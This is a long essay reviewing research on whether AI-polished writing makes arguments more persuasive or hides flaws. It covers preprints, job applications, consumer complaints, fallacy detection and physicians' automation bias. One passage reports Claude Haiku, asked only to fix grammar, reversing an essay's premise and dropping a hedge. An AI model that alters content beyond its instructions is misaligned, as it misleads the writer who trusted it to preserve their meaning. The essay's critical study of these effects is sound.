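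Clear writing is a sign of good thinking when it takes muddled thinkers more effort than careful ones, however much effort it takes overall. If every parent needed eight hours to write a clear letter, they would all write one, and the board would again learn nothing from its clarity. Correct spelling was therefore probably never much of a guide to reasoning, since a muddled thinker can use a dictionary as easily as a careful one. Putting points in a logical order was harder for people who didn't understand how the points connected, at least until chatbots could do it for them.

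### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists, too, often take good writing as a sign of good research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined whether AI has changed what a paper's style reveals about its quality. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

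To find AI-assisted papers, the team took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared the two sets to find which words GPT-3.5 used more often. A statistical model then estimated how much of each later abstract had the AI pattern, and the team classed a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10%. On a sample of arXiv papers, these estimates had a 0.64 correlation with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector.

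They measured style with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, reversed so that a higher score means harder text:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

The researchers treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023. Among papers without detectable AI assistance, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published. Among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average, the relationship reversed in all three repositories, and greater complexity went with a lower chance of publication. The same reversal appeared for promotional language and longer words, but it was much weaker for sentence length, so vocabulary seems to be the main cause.

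The differences are modest. A 20-point rise in complexity is equivalent to about a quarter of a syllable more per word. The regression results in Kusumegi and colleagues' supplement imply that on arXiv, this rise goes with roughly 8% higher odds of publication for papers without AI and 16% lower odds for AI-assisted ones. After adjusting for each paper's field and the month it appeared, the figures shrink to about 4% higher and 4% lower.

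Publication is a slow and partial measure of quality, so the team also examined about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public even for rejected papers. They found the same reversal, and again it was small. A 20-point rise in complexity went with a review score (from 1 to 10) about 0.1 points higher for papers written without AI and 0.06 points lower for AI-assisted ones. Even for papers written without AI, complexity was evidently a weak guide to quality.

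Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But reviewers, who decide what gets published, responded less favorably to AI-assisted papers with complex prose, so the data do not show that the language fooled them. Readers who skim abstracts and still take learned vocabulary as a sign of quality might be fooled, but the study did not test them.

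The team also acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. Researchers with weaker results may leave more of the writing to AI, which would give their abstracts longer words. Reviewers may have recognised the chatbot's vocabulary and marked papers down for it. The detector covers only abstracts and probably misses AI text that authors edited heavily. The data predate reasoning models, which may write in a different style.

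The study's most important limit for questions about fluency is that it measures linguistic complexity as the opposite of reading ease. Among papers written without AI, those that did better were harder to read by the Flesch formula, perhaps because technical vocabulary suggests expertise. The study therefore supports the idea that a cue loses value when it becomes easy to produce, but it does not show that readable prose was ever a sign of good research.

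### Cover letters

Researchers can study readers' responses more closely in job applications, because they can see whom employers contact and hire. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects and attach a written proposal. Galdin explains in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes. A quick way to judge ability is therefore valuable to them.

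Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. By 2024, the same difference in score helped as much as a price cut of about $15. Proposals that took longer to write had previously been more tailored, but among those written with the platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

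They also estimate that if written proposals carried no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulated market, not from observed hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found no detectable change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed on the same platform in the five months after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. Five months may be too short for the damage to appear.

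Cui and colleagues found that employers changed how they read. The link between how well a cover letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. The platform did not tell employers which workers had used the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so.

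Both studies concern tailoring rather than polish. Cui and colleagues used a measure that compares keywords and does not account for style. Galdin and Silbert did score general writing quality and relevance, and found that employers placed no statistically significant value on them even before AI. One explanation from signalling theory is that a worker can paste the same excellent letter into a hundred applications, so good prose reveals little about how much effort she put into any one of them.

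*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Netherlands in which 137 students wrote cover letters to four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. The companies' recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants gained most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letters. ChatGPT cut language errors by 39% but used longer words, and its improvements came in standard passages such as the introduction. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. They cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, which ChatGPT did not improve.

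### Reputation and the second-language writer

Readers who stop trusting the writing may look for signs that are harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and her chance of hearing from an employer grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived, but they found no such change in job offers. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that journal editors and reviewers will likewise rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions. A school board might pay more attention to letters from people its members know.

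Reputation is evidence about a person's past work, so it may be a poor guide to the argument in front of the reader. Relying on it also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they can write a careful letter in an evening but a reputation can take years to build.

Before AI, treating polished prose as a sign of good thinking was unfair to people who reason well but write in a second language. Suppose 80% of native speakers' well-argued letters were polished, but only 40% of second-language writers' were. A board that accepted only polished letters would have turned down 20% of the good arguments from the first group and 60% from the second. If chatbots raised both shares to 95%, the board would turn down only 5% from each group, though it would also accept more weak arguments.

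Kusumegi and colleagues' data suggest that AI helps substantially with English. On bioRxiv, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more papers after they began using AI, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 40% more. These figures rely on guesses about researchers' first language and don't measure the papers' quality.

A trial by Wiles and colleagues, discussed by both Abbas Nejad and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, provides better evidence that polish can help without misleading. It gave jobseekers, most of whom were not native English speakers, a program that suggested corrections to their writing but did not write for them. They were more successful in finding work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. If the errors had been a useful sign of poor ability, hiding them should have left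 more employers disappointed. Wiles and colleagues argue that correct writing makes an applicant's real merits easier to see.

That result concerns corrections to short résumés, and it may not apply when a chatbot structures an argument or tailors a letter to its reader. Even where AI removes the penalty for imperfect English, greater reliance on pedigree could reverse part of the gain. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that this would disadvantage the researchers whom AI had just helped to compete.

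## Does AI editing make the same case more convincing?

People who ask a chatbot to "improve" a text usually don't tell it to keep the argument the same. An experiment that uses this kind of request isolates the effect of prose only if the model leaves the argument unchanged.

### What changes when a model improves an argument

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus compared original and rewritten texts on 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and effect on the reader. The longer texts shrank by 5% to 37%. Words of four to six syllables became more common and shorter ones rarer, while the overall structure of each text became simpler. The largest model often gave each paragraph a heading that stated its claim and sometimes turned loosely connected paragraphs into bullet points.

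Student essays about self-driving cars also lost between five and nine premise sentences each, according to a program that sorts sentences into claims, premises and other material. Huber and Niklaus think the models merged premises into fewer sentences, but a sentence count can't show whether any reasons were dropped.

The rewrites scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence in almost every comparison, but language models gave those scores. The collection includes three successive drafts of each self-driving car essay, and the students wrote the second after receiving expert feedback. Huber and Niklaus expected the models to improve the later drafts less because those drafts had fewer flaws, but for two of the models, the gain was largest on the second draft. The scores may simply reflect language models' preference for text in their own style.

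Huber and Niklaus conclude that rewriting did not change what the texts meant. They based this on automatic measures of tone and structure and on reading ten texts from each collection, but did not assess logical soundness. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached the opposite conclusion using first drafts of the same self-driving car essays. They gave 86 essays to three newer models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, together with the expert's feedback and one of several instructions, one of which was to correct only the grammar.

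The researchers measured changes in meaning with a program that places texts with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. When students revised their own essays, the essays moved a little, in various directions. The models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when instructed to correct grammar or make minimal edits. These distances partly reflect wording, so they don't prove that the arguments changed. The feedback may also have prompted some changes in content, although the models changed the emotional tone even more without it.

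The individual examples are more convincing. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When instructed to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the premise. In its version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, yet America is still not ready. It also removed "perhaps", which makes the argument sound more confident even though the premise now counts against the conclusion.

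Strict instructions reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) instructed language models to rewrite consumer complaints in different styles while preserving every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One reported that 3.3% of the rewrites changed a fact in a way that could affect the outcome, and the other reported 11.7%. At those rates, most pairs make a fair comparison, but an experimenter still has to check each one.

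### Complaints to financial firms

The largest study of AI-assisted prose in real disputes, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), analysed 1,134,512 complaints made to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. In these complaints, consumers describe a problem with a bank or other financial firm, and the firm has to respond. A complaint counted as successful if the firm offered relief, such as money or a change to the terms of a loan.

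The researchers ran every complaint through a commercial AI detector and labelled it "likely AI" if the detector gave at least a 99% probability of AI writing. The share of likely-AI complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which uses a different detection method, puts the share at 17.7% through August 2024. The 99% threshold avoids most false alarms. It probably also limits the likely-AI group to complaints that a chatbot wrote or heavily rewrote, excluding those where it only fixed the spelling.

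After ChatGPT's release, firms granted relief to 49.3% of likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of likely-human ones (those with an AI score of 5% or less). Shin and colleagues reported in a 2024 version of the paper that firms granted relief to 32.5% of all complaints in the year before the release. Relief therefore seems to have become more common even for people who wrote their own complaints.

The gap of 9.4 percentage points may not be due to AI, because people who use chatbots might have stronger cases or be more persistent. To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which affect whether people use AI but can affect the outcome only through that use. If relief is more common where the instrument makes AI use more common, AI use must be the reason.

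They used two instruments, both measured by zip code before ChatGPT existed, and both predicted AI use. One was the share of households with internet access, which people need to use a chatbot. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home and so have more reason to want help with their writing.

A first model used the instruments and details of the complaint and the area to predict whether each complaint was likely written with AI. The difference between that prediction and the person's actual AI use stands in for hidden traits that make people use AI. A second model estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), after adjusting for this difference, the month, the state, the type of product and problem, local income and education, and a numerical summary of the complaint's content.

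The method fails if the instruments affect relief in some other way, for example if firms treat customers from well-connected areas better. Such an influence should also have existed before ChatGPT, so Shin and colleagues ran a falsification test on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022. They found no statistically significant link between either instrument and relief.

This test is weaker than it seems because the instruments affect AI use so little. Based on the published figures, about 4% of the complaints in the main analysis were likely AI. Moving from a zip code where 10% of residents speak another language at home to one where 60% do would raise that share by only about half a percentage point. If AI adds 6.9 points to the chance of relief, the overall relief rate should rise by about 0.04 points. The falsification test's confidence interval for the same comparison runs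 from roughly −0.5 to +0.7 points, so the test could easily miss another influence ten times as strong as the one through AI. The narrow interval around the 6.9-point estimate probably comes more from the form of the statistical model than from the instruments.

There are other reasons for caution. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may have drawn in people who would not otherwise have complained, and whose cases may differ. The adjustment for content is also rough, because a numerical summary of a complaint may not reflect a reference to the relevant law that a chatbot added. And a firm can grant relief without finding the complaint convincing, for example because legal-sounding writing makes the person seem more likely to hire a lawyer.

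### Three experiments with the facts held constant

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints in three ways, to make each one clearer, more coherent or more professional. They picked these qualities because people in a pilot study most wanted help with them. In another pilot, 490 people rated the complaints on seven-point scales. Average clarity rose from 4.74 to about 5.8 and professionalism from 4.16 to about 5.9, whichever quality ChatGPT was asked to improve.

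In the main experiments, people imagined handling complaints for a financial firm. Each read five complaints about different problems, some edited and some not, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Nobody saw two versions of the same complaint.

| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Average gain from editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20 originals, 60 edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
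| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | Same as experiment 1 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 originals, 50 edited versions of similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

In another pilot, 216 people rated 108 older complaints on the same scale, without knowing that firms had paid compensation for half of them. The compensated complaints scored 0.53 points higher. The gains from editing were a bit more than half as large as that gap in the first two experiments, and about one-third as large in the third experiment.

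The third experiment matters most for the question of prose, because the edited complaints in the first two were longer than the originals. Readers might have taken the length as a sign of a serious case, or the added words might have included more detail. With length matched, the effect was smaller but still present. The drop may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the third experiment used only edits for clarity, which had gained just 0.26 points in the first. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the remaining drop.

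Shin and colleagues call this a presentation effect, meaning that the way a case is written changes readers' decisions while its facts stay the same. Their experiments are good evidence for it. Changed facts could explain the whole result only if many of the edits had altered them, and the effect appeared with two sets of complaints and in people with relevant work experience.

The size of the effect in a real complaints department is less certain, because no participant was spending a firm's money or had a policy to follow. Participants also saw a mix of rough and polished complaints, which may have exaggerated the effect.

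### Messages that only feel easier

The complaint experiments did not measure how easy the texts felt to read, so they can't show that processing fluency caused the effect. A more professional tone might have caused it instead. The preprint *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* addresses fluency more directly. Across four experiments, readers judged persuasive messages written by the model GPT-4o and by ordinary people.

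In the first two experiments, readers found GPT-4o's messages easier to read than the human ones, judged them more truthful and liked them more, although the human messages were easier to read by objective measures. The result was the same in the third experiment, which matched the two sets of messages for objective reading ease.

A difference in content could still have explained all of these results. GPT-4o might use more typical arguments, which feel easy because readers have met them before. The fourth experiment therefore matched the arguments as well, and readers still found GPT-4o's messages easier and truer. This is close to the comparison needed for the homework letters, between the same reasons in a person's words and in a chatbot's.

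Other studies have found the same mismatch between readability formulas and readers, who can evidently find a model's prose easy despite its long words. These studies did not compare texts with the same content, however. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and judged the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people's debate text was easier to read than GPT-4's by the Flesch formula.

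The preprint suggests that this is because readers, on one theory, constantly predict the next words. Language models generate text in much the same way, so their sentences tend to go where readers expect. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) complicates this explanation. It compares 496 articles with AI rewrites, using a model trained on people's eye movements to predict how long each would take to read. The rewrites had more predictable wording, but the model predicted more reading time per word. It predicted slightly less time in total because the rewrites had fewer words. If real readers behave as the model predicts, AI rewrites may feel easier partly because they are shorter.

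The preprint claims only that ease of reading "could contribute" to the persuasiveness of AI text. A reader who likes a message for another reason, such as its polite tone, may also rate it as easier to read and truer. To show that ease is the cause, researchers would have to vary it separately, for instance by having the model write smooth and awkward versions of the same message.

Prose also does not seem to need a confident or emotional tone to be convincing. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025) compared health fact-checking articles written by AI and by experts. The AI articles expressed less certainty and used fewer persuasive strategies, but more than 60% of responses from 99 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, favoured them for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. The articles differed in content as well as style, so the AI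 articles' content may have justified this preference.

### Which complaints gained?

A presentation effect is compatible with readers judging better, worse or just as well as before. Suppose that half of a firm's complaints deserve relief, and that it grants relief to 40% of them overall. After AI editing, it grants relief to 47%, a rise about as large as the one that Shin and colleagues estimated. These invented figures show three ways in which that could happen:

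| | Deserving complaints granted relief | Undeserving complaints granted relief | All complaints granted relief | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 60% | 20% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Only deserving complaints gain | 74% | 20% | 47% | 1.48 |
| Both gain equally | 67% | 27% | 47% | 1.05 |
| Only undeserving complaints gain | 60% | 34% | 47% | 0.67 |

If AI editing helps only deserving complaints, handlers get better at telling them from undeserving ones. If it helps both kinds equally, handlers' judgment hardly changes, and if it helps only undeserving complaints, their judgment gets worse. The complaints study mainly reports the average gain, which could be the same in all three cases.

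The third experiment could have provided a better test. Its 50 original complaints came from the pilot in which half had won money and half had not, so comparing how much editing helped each half would have roughly indicated whether it favoured the better cases. In the main article, however, Shin and colleagues report only the overall effect of editing. A firm's decision is also an imperfect guide to merit, since firms sometimes refuse good claims and pay bad ones to get rid of them. A proper test would need experts to judge each case from the full records.

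Priest came closer to such a test, but with AI systems making the decisions instead of people. He rewrote complaints from the same government database in the styles of people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. He also changed the facts in 200 complaints. One version added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake or something she had agreed to. The three systems he tested responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to these changes in facts than to changes in style.

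In a further test, GPT-4o mini rewrote the strengthened and weakened complaints into standard styles, such as plain and polite, and then decided them. The gap between its decisions on strong and weak complaints stayed at 96% to 102% of its original size, so rewriting barely affected its ability to tell them apart. Style still mattered in some cases. Across the three systems, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

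These results may not carry over to people. Psychologists explain fluency effects by a feeling of ease, and there is no good reason to assume a language model relies on anything similar. Priest's altered facts were also hard to miss. A handler who overlooks a gap in someone's reasoning may still notice a documented bank error, however the complaint is written. Experiments that ask people to find flaws can test whether they miss such gaps in reasoning.

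### The case for clarity

Shin and colleagues explain their results with the elaboration likelihood model. They suggest that clarity, fluency and professionalism work as "peripheral cues", which sway readers without close thought about the case. If so, these qualities should help weak complaints about as much as strong ones.

But clear writing may affect a handler's decision by helping her understand the case. She can't judge whether the bank did wrong if she can't work out what it did, or in what order. If so, strong complaints should gain most, and some weak ones should do worse because their flaws are easier to see. Shin and colleagues leave open whether clearer complaints help firms concentrate on the merits. Their experiments fit both this explanation and the view that clarity is a peripheral cue.

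There is good evidence that simpler AI prose can help people understand. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared scientists' summaries of their own papers for a general audience with simpler summaries by GPT-4. After reading GPT-4's summaries, people understood the research better and described it in more detail. They also found the scientists more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent. The study did not test whether readers could tell good research from bad, but they would struggle to do so without understanding it.

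Older persuasion research is consistent with this. Argument strength affects readers less when the wording is hard to follow, presumably because they can't tell how strong the argument is. Making such a text clearer should therefore widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* offers the best evidence from real decisions. It reports a trial by Wiles and colleagues of nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. Those who received help with their writing were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. Their employers were no less satisfied, so the extra hires were probably not mistakes. The complaints study has no comparable check, such as a later review of whether the firms should have paid.

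Shin and colleagues report one finding that seems to support the defence of clarity. After adjusting for everything they could measure, they estimate that the people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. They infer that AI acts as an "equalizer" for people who struggle to put their case. Some of these people surely had good claims and poor English, and for them a chatbot corrects an injustice. But others may have been less likely to get relief because their claims were weak, and the estimate can't separate the two groups.

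Improving clarity can also help more when the original is hard to follow. If a complaint jumbles its dates and never says what the bank charged, a rewrite may reveal a good case that the handler would have missed. Readers gave the unedited complaints in the experiments 4.74 out of 7 for clarity, which is above the middle of the scale, and the homework letter was easy enough to follow even with the error "in are district". Where readers could already understand the argument, better comprehension can explain less of the persuasiveness that polish adds.

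## Do readers miss more flaws in AI-written text?

Several teams have recently tested whether people catch known flaws in AI-written text. None varied fluency alone, so their results are only indirect evidence of its effect. They show how often people overlook errors in well-written text, and how hard it is to tell whether the prose is the reason.

### Fallacies with added emotion

In Chen and colleagues' experiment in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, as in the case of the homework letter, a model rewrote bad arguments and was meant to keep their flaws. The researchers took short arguments from educational websites, each an example of one of five fallacies: generalising from too few cases, taking one event to be the cause of another without good grounds, attacking a person instead of her argument, treating popularity as proof, and using the conclusion as a premise. One argument was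 that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around a room, but the argument still rested on popularity.

The team first tried eight models and four ways of adding emotion. People checked 200 of the rewrites and found that 89% still contained the original fallacy. The team then dropped one method, vivid language, because it often disrupted the reasoning, and kept the best model from each of four families. The main study used 200 original arguments and 800 rewrites, which added a personal story, a mental picture or emotionally loaded words.

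Three people judged each argument. All were native English speakers with some higher education, and they had first taken a quiz of five simple examples, averaging 3.8 correct answers. For each argument, they named the fallacy or chose "none", and rated how convincing they found the argument from 1 to 5.

Readers labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious but only 86% of the rewrites, a relative drop of 5.5%. Their F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell further, by 14.5% (from 0.56 to about 0.48). F1 combines recall and precision. For faulty generalisations, for example, recall is the share that readers label as such, and precision is the share of arguments given that label that really are faulty generalisations.

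F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of arguments contains 40 faulty generalisations, and a reader labels 50 arguments as faulty generalisations, 30 of them correctly. Her recall is 30/40, or 0.75, her precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and her F1 is 0.67. If she gave every argument that label, her recall would be perfect but her precision would be poor, so her F1 would be low. Chen and colleagues calculated F1 for each type of fallacy and averaged the results.

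The drops in detection rate and F1 reflect different failures. A reader who says that the ferret argument confuses cause and effect has noticed a flaw but named the wrong one, which lowers F1 but not the detection rate. If the only change had been that readers answered "none" slightly more often, at random, recall would have fallen by 5.5% and F1 by only about 3%. Most of the fall in F1 must therefore come from readers who objected but gave the wrong reason.

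Emotion may have clouded their judgment, but the rewriting may also have made the right label less obvious. Adding a personal story to an argument from popularity introduces a second fallacy, generalising from one case, which a reader could fairly name instead. In another example, the original said that people who don't like K-pop are racist, and the model changed "don't like" to "hate". The conclusion still doesn't follow, but it is a smaller leap from hating K-pop than from not liking it.

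Changes like this could also explain some of the drop in detection. In the team's check, 11% of rewrites did not preserve the original reasoning, more than twice the five-point drop. The share was probably smaller in the main study, which excluded the method and models that did worst. Even so, a few dozen rewrites that softened or removed a fallacy would explain much of the drop.

The experiment also contained no sound arguments, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether readers became less discerning or only more accepting. The answer "none" is ambiguous too, because readers were told to choose it if they saw a fallacy outside the five types.

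On average, people rated the rewrites only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. This seems to suggest that missing a fallacy hardly matters, but the individual ratings suggest otherwise. When a reader found no fallacy in an argument, she rated it about 0.9 standard deviations above average. If five more readers in a hundred overlook the flaw, and each then rates the argument about one standard deviation higher, the average rises by 0.05, close to the actual result. A tiny average gain is therefore compatible with a large effect on the few readers who missed the flaw. (The influence could also run the other way, if readers who liked an argument didn't look hard for its faults.)

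None of this tested fluency. The originals were already short, clean textbook examples, and the people who checked the rewrites found them, if anything, slightly less coherent. Loaded words, which the models inserted throughout an argument, lowered F1 the most for three of the four models. The researchers suggest that an added sentence leaves the original fallacy easy to see, whereas changes throughout the text spread it out. A chatbot that polishes a draft also changes words throughout, so polishing may have a similar effect. But storytelling, which added a sentence, lowered F1 about as much on average, so this explanation is doubtful.

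### Planted errors in AI explanations

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) included both correct and flawed texts, so their results can separate sensitivity from bias. They asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology to judge 15 GPT-5 responses. The responses answered questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question is whether a short statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption.

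In each response, GPT-5 reasoned step by step and then gave a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers planted errors in seven of the responses by making the conclusion wrong while leaving the reasoning intact. Participants then said whether each response was correct. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length.

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's estimates of how often people judged correctly. The others are calculated with the standard formulas for d′ and c. The ranges are approximate and are calculated as if the two estimates in each row were independent.

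| Length of response | Flawed responses flagged (H) | Correct responses flagged (F) | d′ | Rough 95% range for d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.1 | −0.8 to 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.66 |

With short responses, people objected to correct answers slightly more often than to flawed ones, so they could not tell the two apart. With medium-length responses, they could tell them apart moderately well. At every length, they were reluctant to object, as the positive values of c show.

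The errors were not subtle, because each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it. Some participants noticed this; one said "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But participants missed the errors in about three-quarters of the flawed short responses and almost half of the flawed medium ones. Friedman and colleagues say that people often trusted the steps and then accepted the conclusion without comparing the two.

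They suggest that medium-length responses give readers enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them. The evidence for this is thin. With seven flawed responses, there were only two or three at each length, so one glaring contradiction in a medium-length response could have produced much of the advantage. The team also used different questions for each length instead of writing the same explanation at three lengths. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder, but it can't do this reliably with so few.

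The experiment also had no group that answered the questions without AI. Watson-Glaser questions are tricky, and a participant who would have got one wrong by herself would agree with GPT-5's wrong conclusion even if its prose didn't influence her. Because GPT-5 wrote every response, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more of the same errors in clumsier writing.

### Physicians and flawed advice

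Experts who know that AI makes mistakes ought to be harder to mislead. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical resources.

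Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of them. Reading the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups read them, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning based on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

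These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the cases where they appeared, they lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 23 points and the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 points.

Both groups in the trial read recommendations in ChatGPT's prose, and only the content differed. The trial is good evidence that well-written but wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it does not show whether the same advice would have misled fewer of them if it had been badly written. NEJM Clinician nevertheless presents the trial as a test of how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap".

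The trial can't separate sensitivity from bias either, because the physicians diagnosed patients without rating the advice. A physician who copied every recommendation would have done well in the first group and badly in the second, and so might one who checked each recommendation carefully but didn't know enough to spot the errors. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, so lack of knowledge may not explain every miss.

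Experts can follow wrong advice even when it comes without persuasive prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

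| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. If a bare category from a machine can have a large effect, the physicians who followed ChatGPT's errors may have done so because the errors came from ChatGPT, whatever the quality of the prose. To show that the prose matters, researchers would need to find that more physicians follow a wrong diagnosis when it is written in fluent sentences than when it is given as a label or a plain note.

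This is also a reason to be cautious about applying these results to AI-assisted prose. The board members think of the letter as the parent's, so they aren't deferring to an AI. They may scrutinise it more than a physician scrutinises ChatGPT, or less if they assume that a person who writes so clearly has thought the matter through.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Explanations shown first had an especially strong effect on physicians. A physician can examine a patient before consulting ChatGPT, but someone reading a memo usually sees the writer's argument before forming a view.

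### Missing a flaw and distrusting a good answer

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) shows what researchers can learn from counting both kinds of mistake. Physicians judged diagnoses from an agentic AI system, which could take a series of actions on its own, and from one that only reasoned about the case. They trusted 23.9% of the agentic system's wrong outputs and 27.4% of the other system's. Researchers who measured only trust in wrong outputs would have found little difference between the two.

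But the physicians distrusted only 4.6% of the agentic system's correct outputs, compared with 52.9% of the other system's. If these percentages are shares of all the wrong and all the correct outputs, d′ was about 2.4 for the agentic system and 0.5 for the other. The physicians were much better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones with the agentic system, even though they let nearly as many errors through. The reason could be the style of the explanations, their content, or how obvious each system's errors were. The comparison can't separate these possible causes, and the 4.6% represents only five cases.

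People can also sense that an answer is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried to diagnose patients with rare blood disorders, first alone and then with a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than their first, or worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning before a third attempt did not help. Yet they tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so at least some seem to have noticed a problem. If an experiment measured only final decisions, physicians who noticed the problem but did no better would appear to have missed it.

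This is less of a problem with the homework letter, because a board member can reject its argument without knowing whether homework raises test scores, whereas a physician who rejects a diagnosis still has to find the right one.

### Can readers tell when an explanation doesn't follow?

Most of the errors discussed so far were wrong answers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used text by GPT-3, an early language model, to test whether people also notice when reasons don't support a conclusion.

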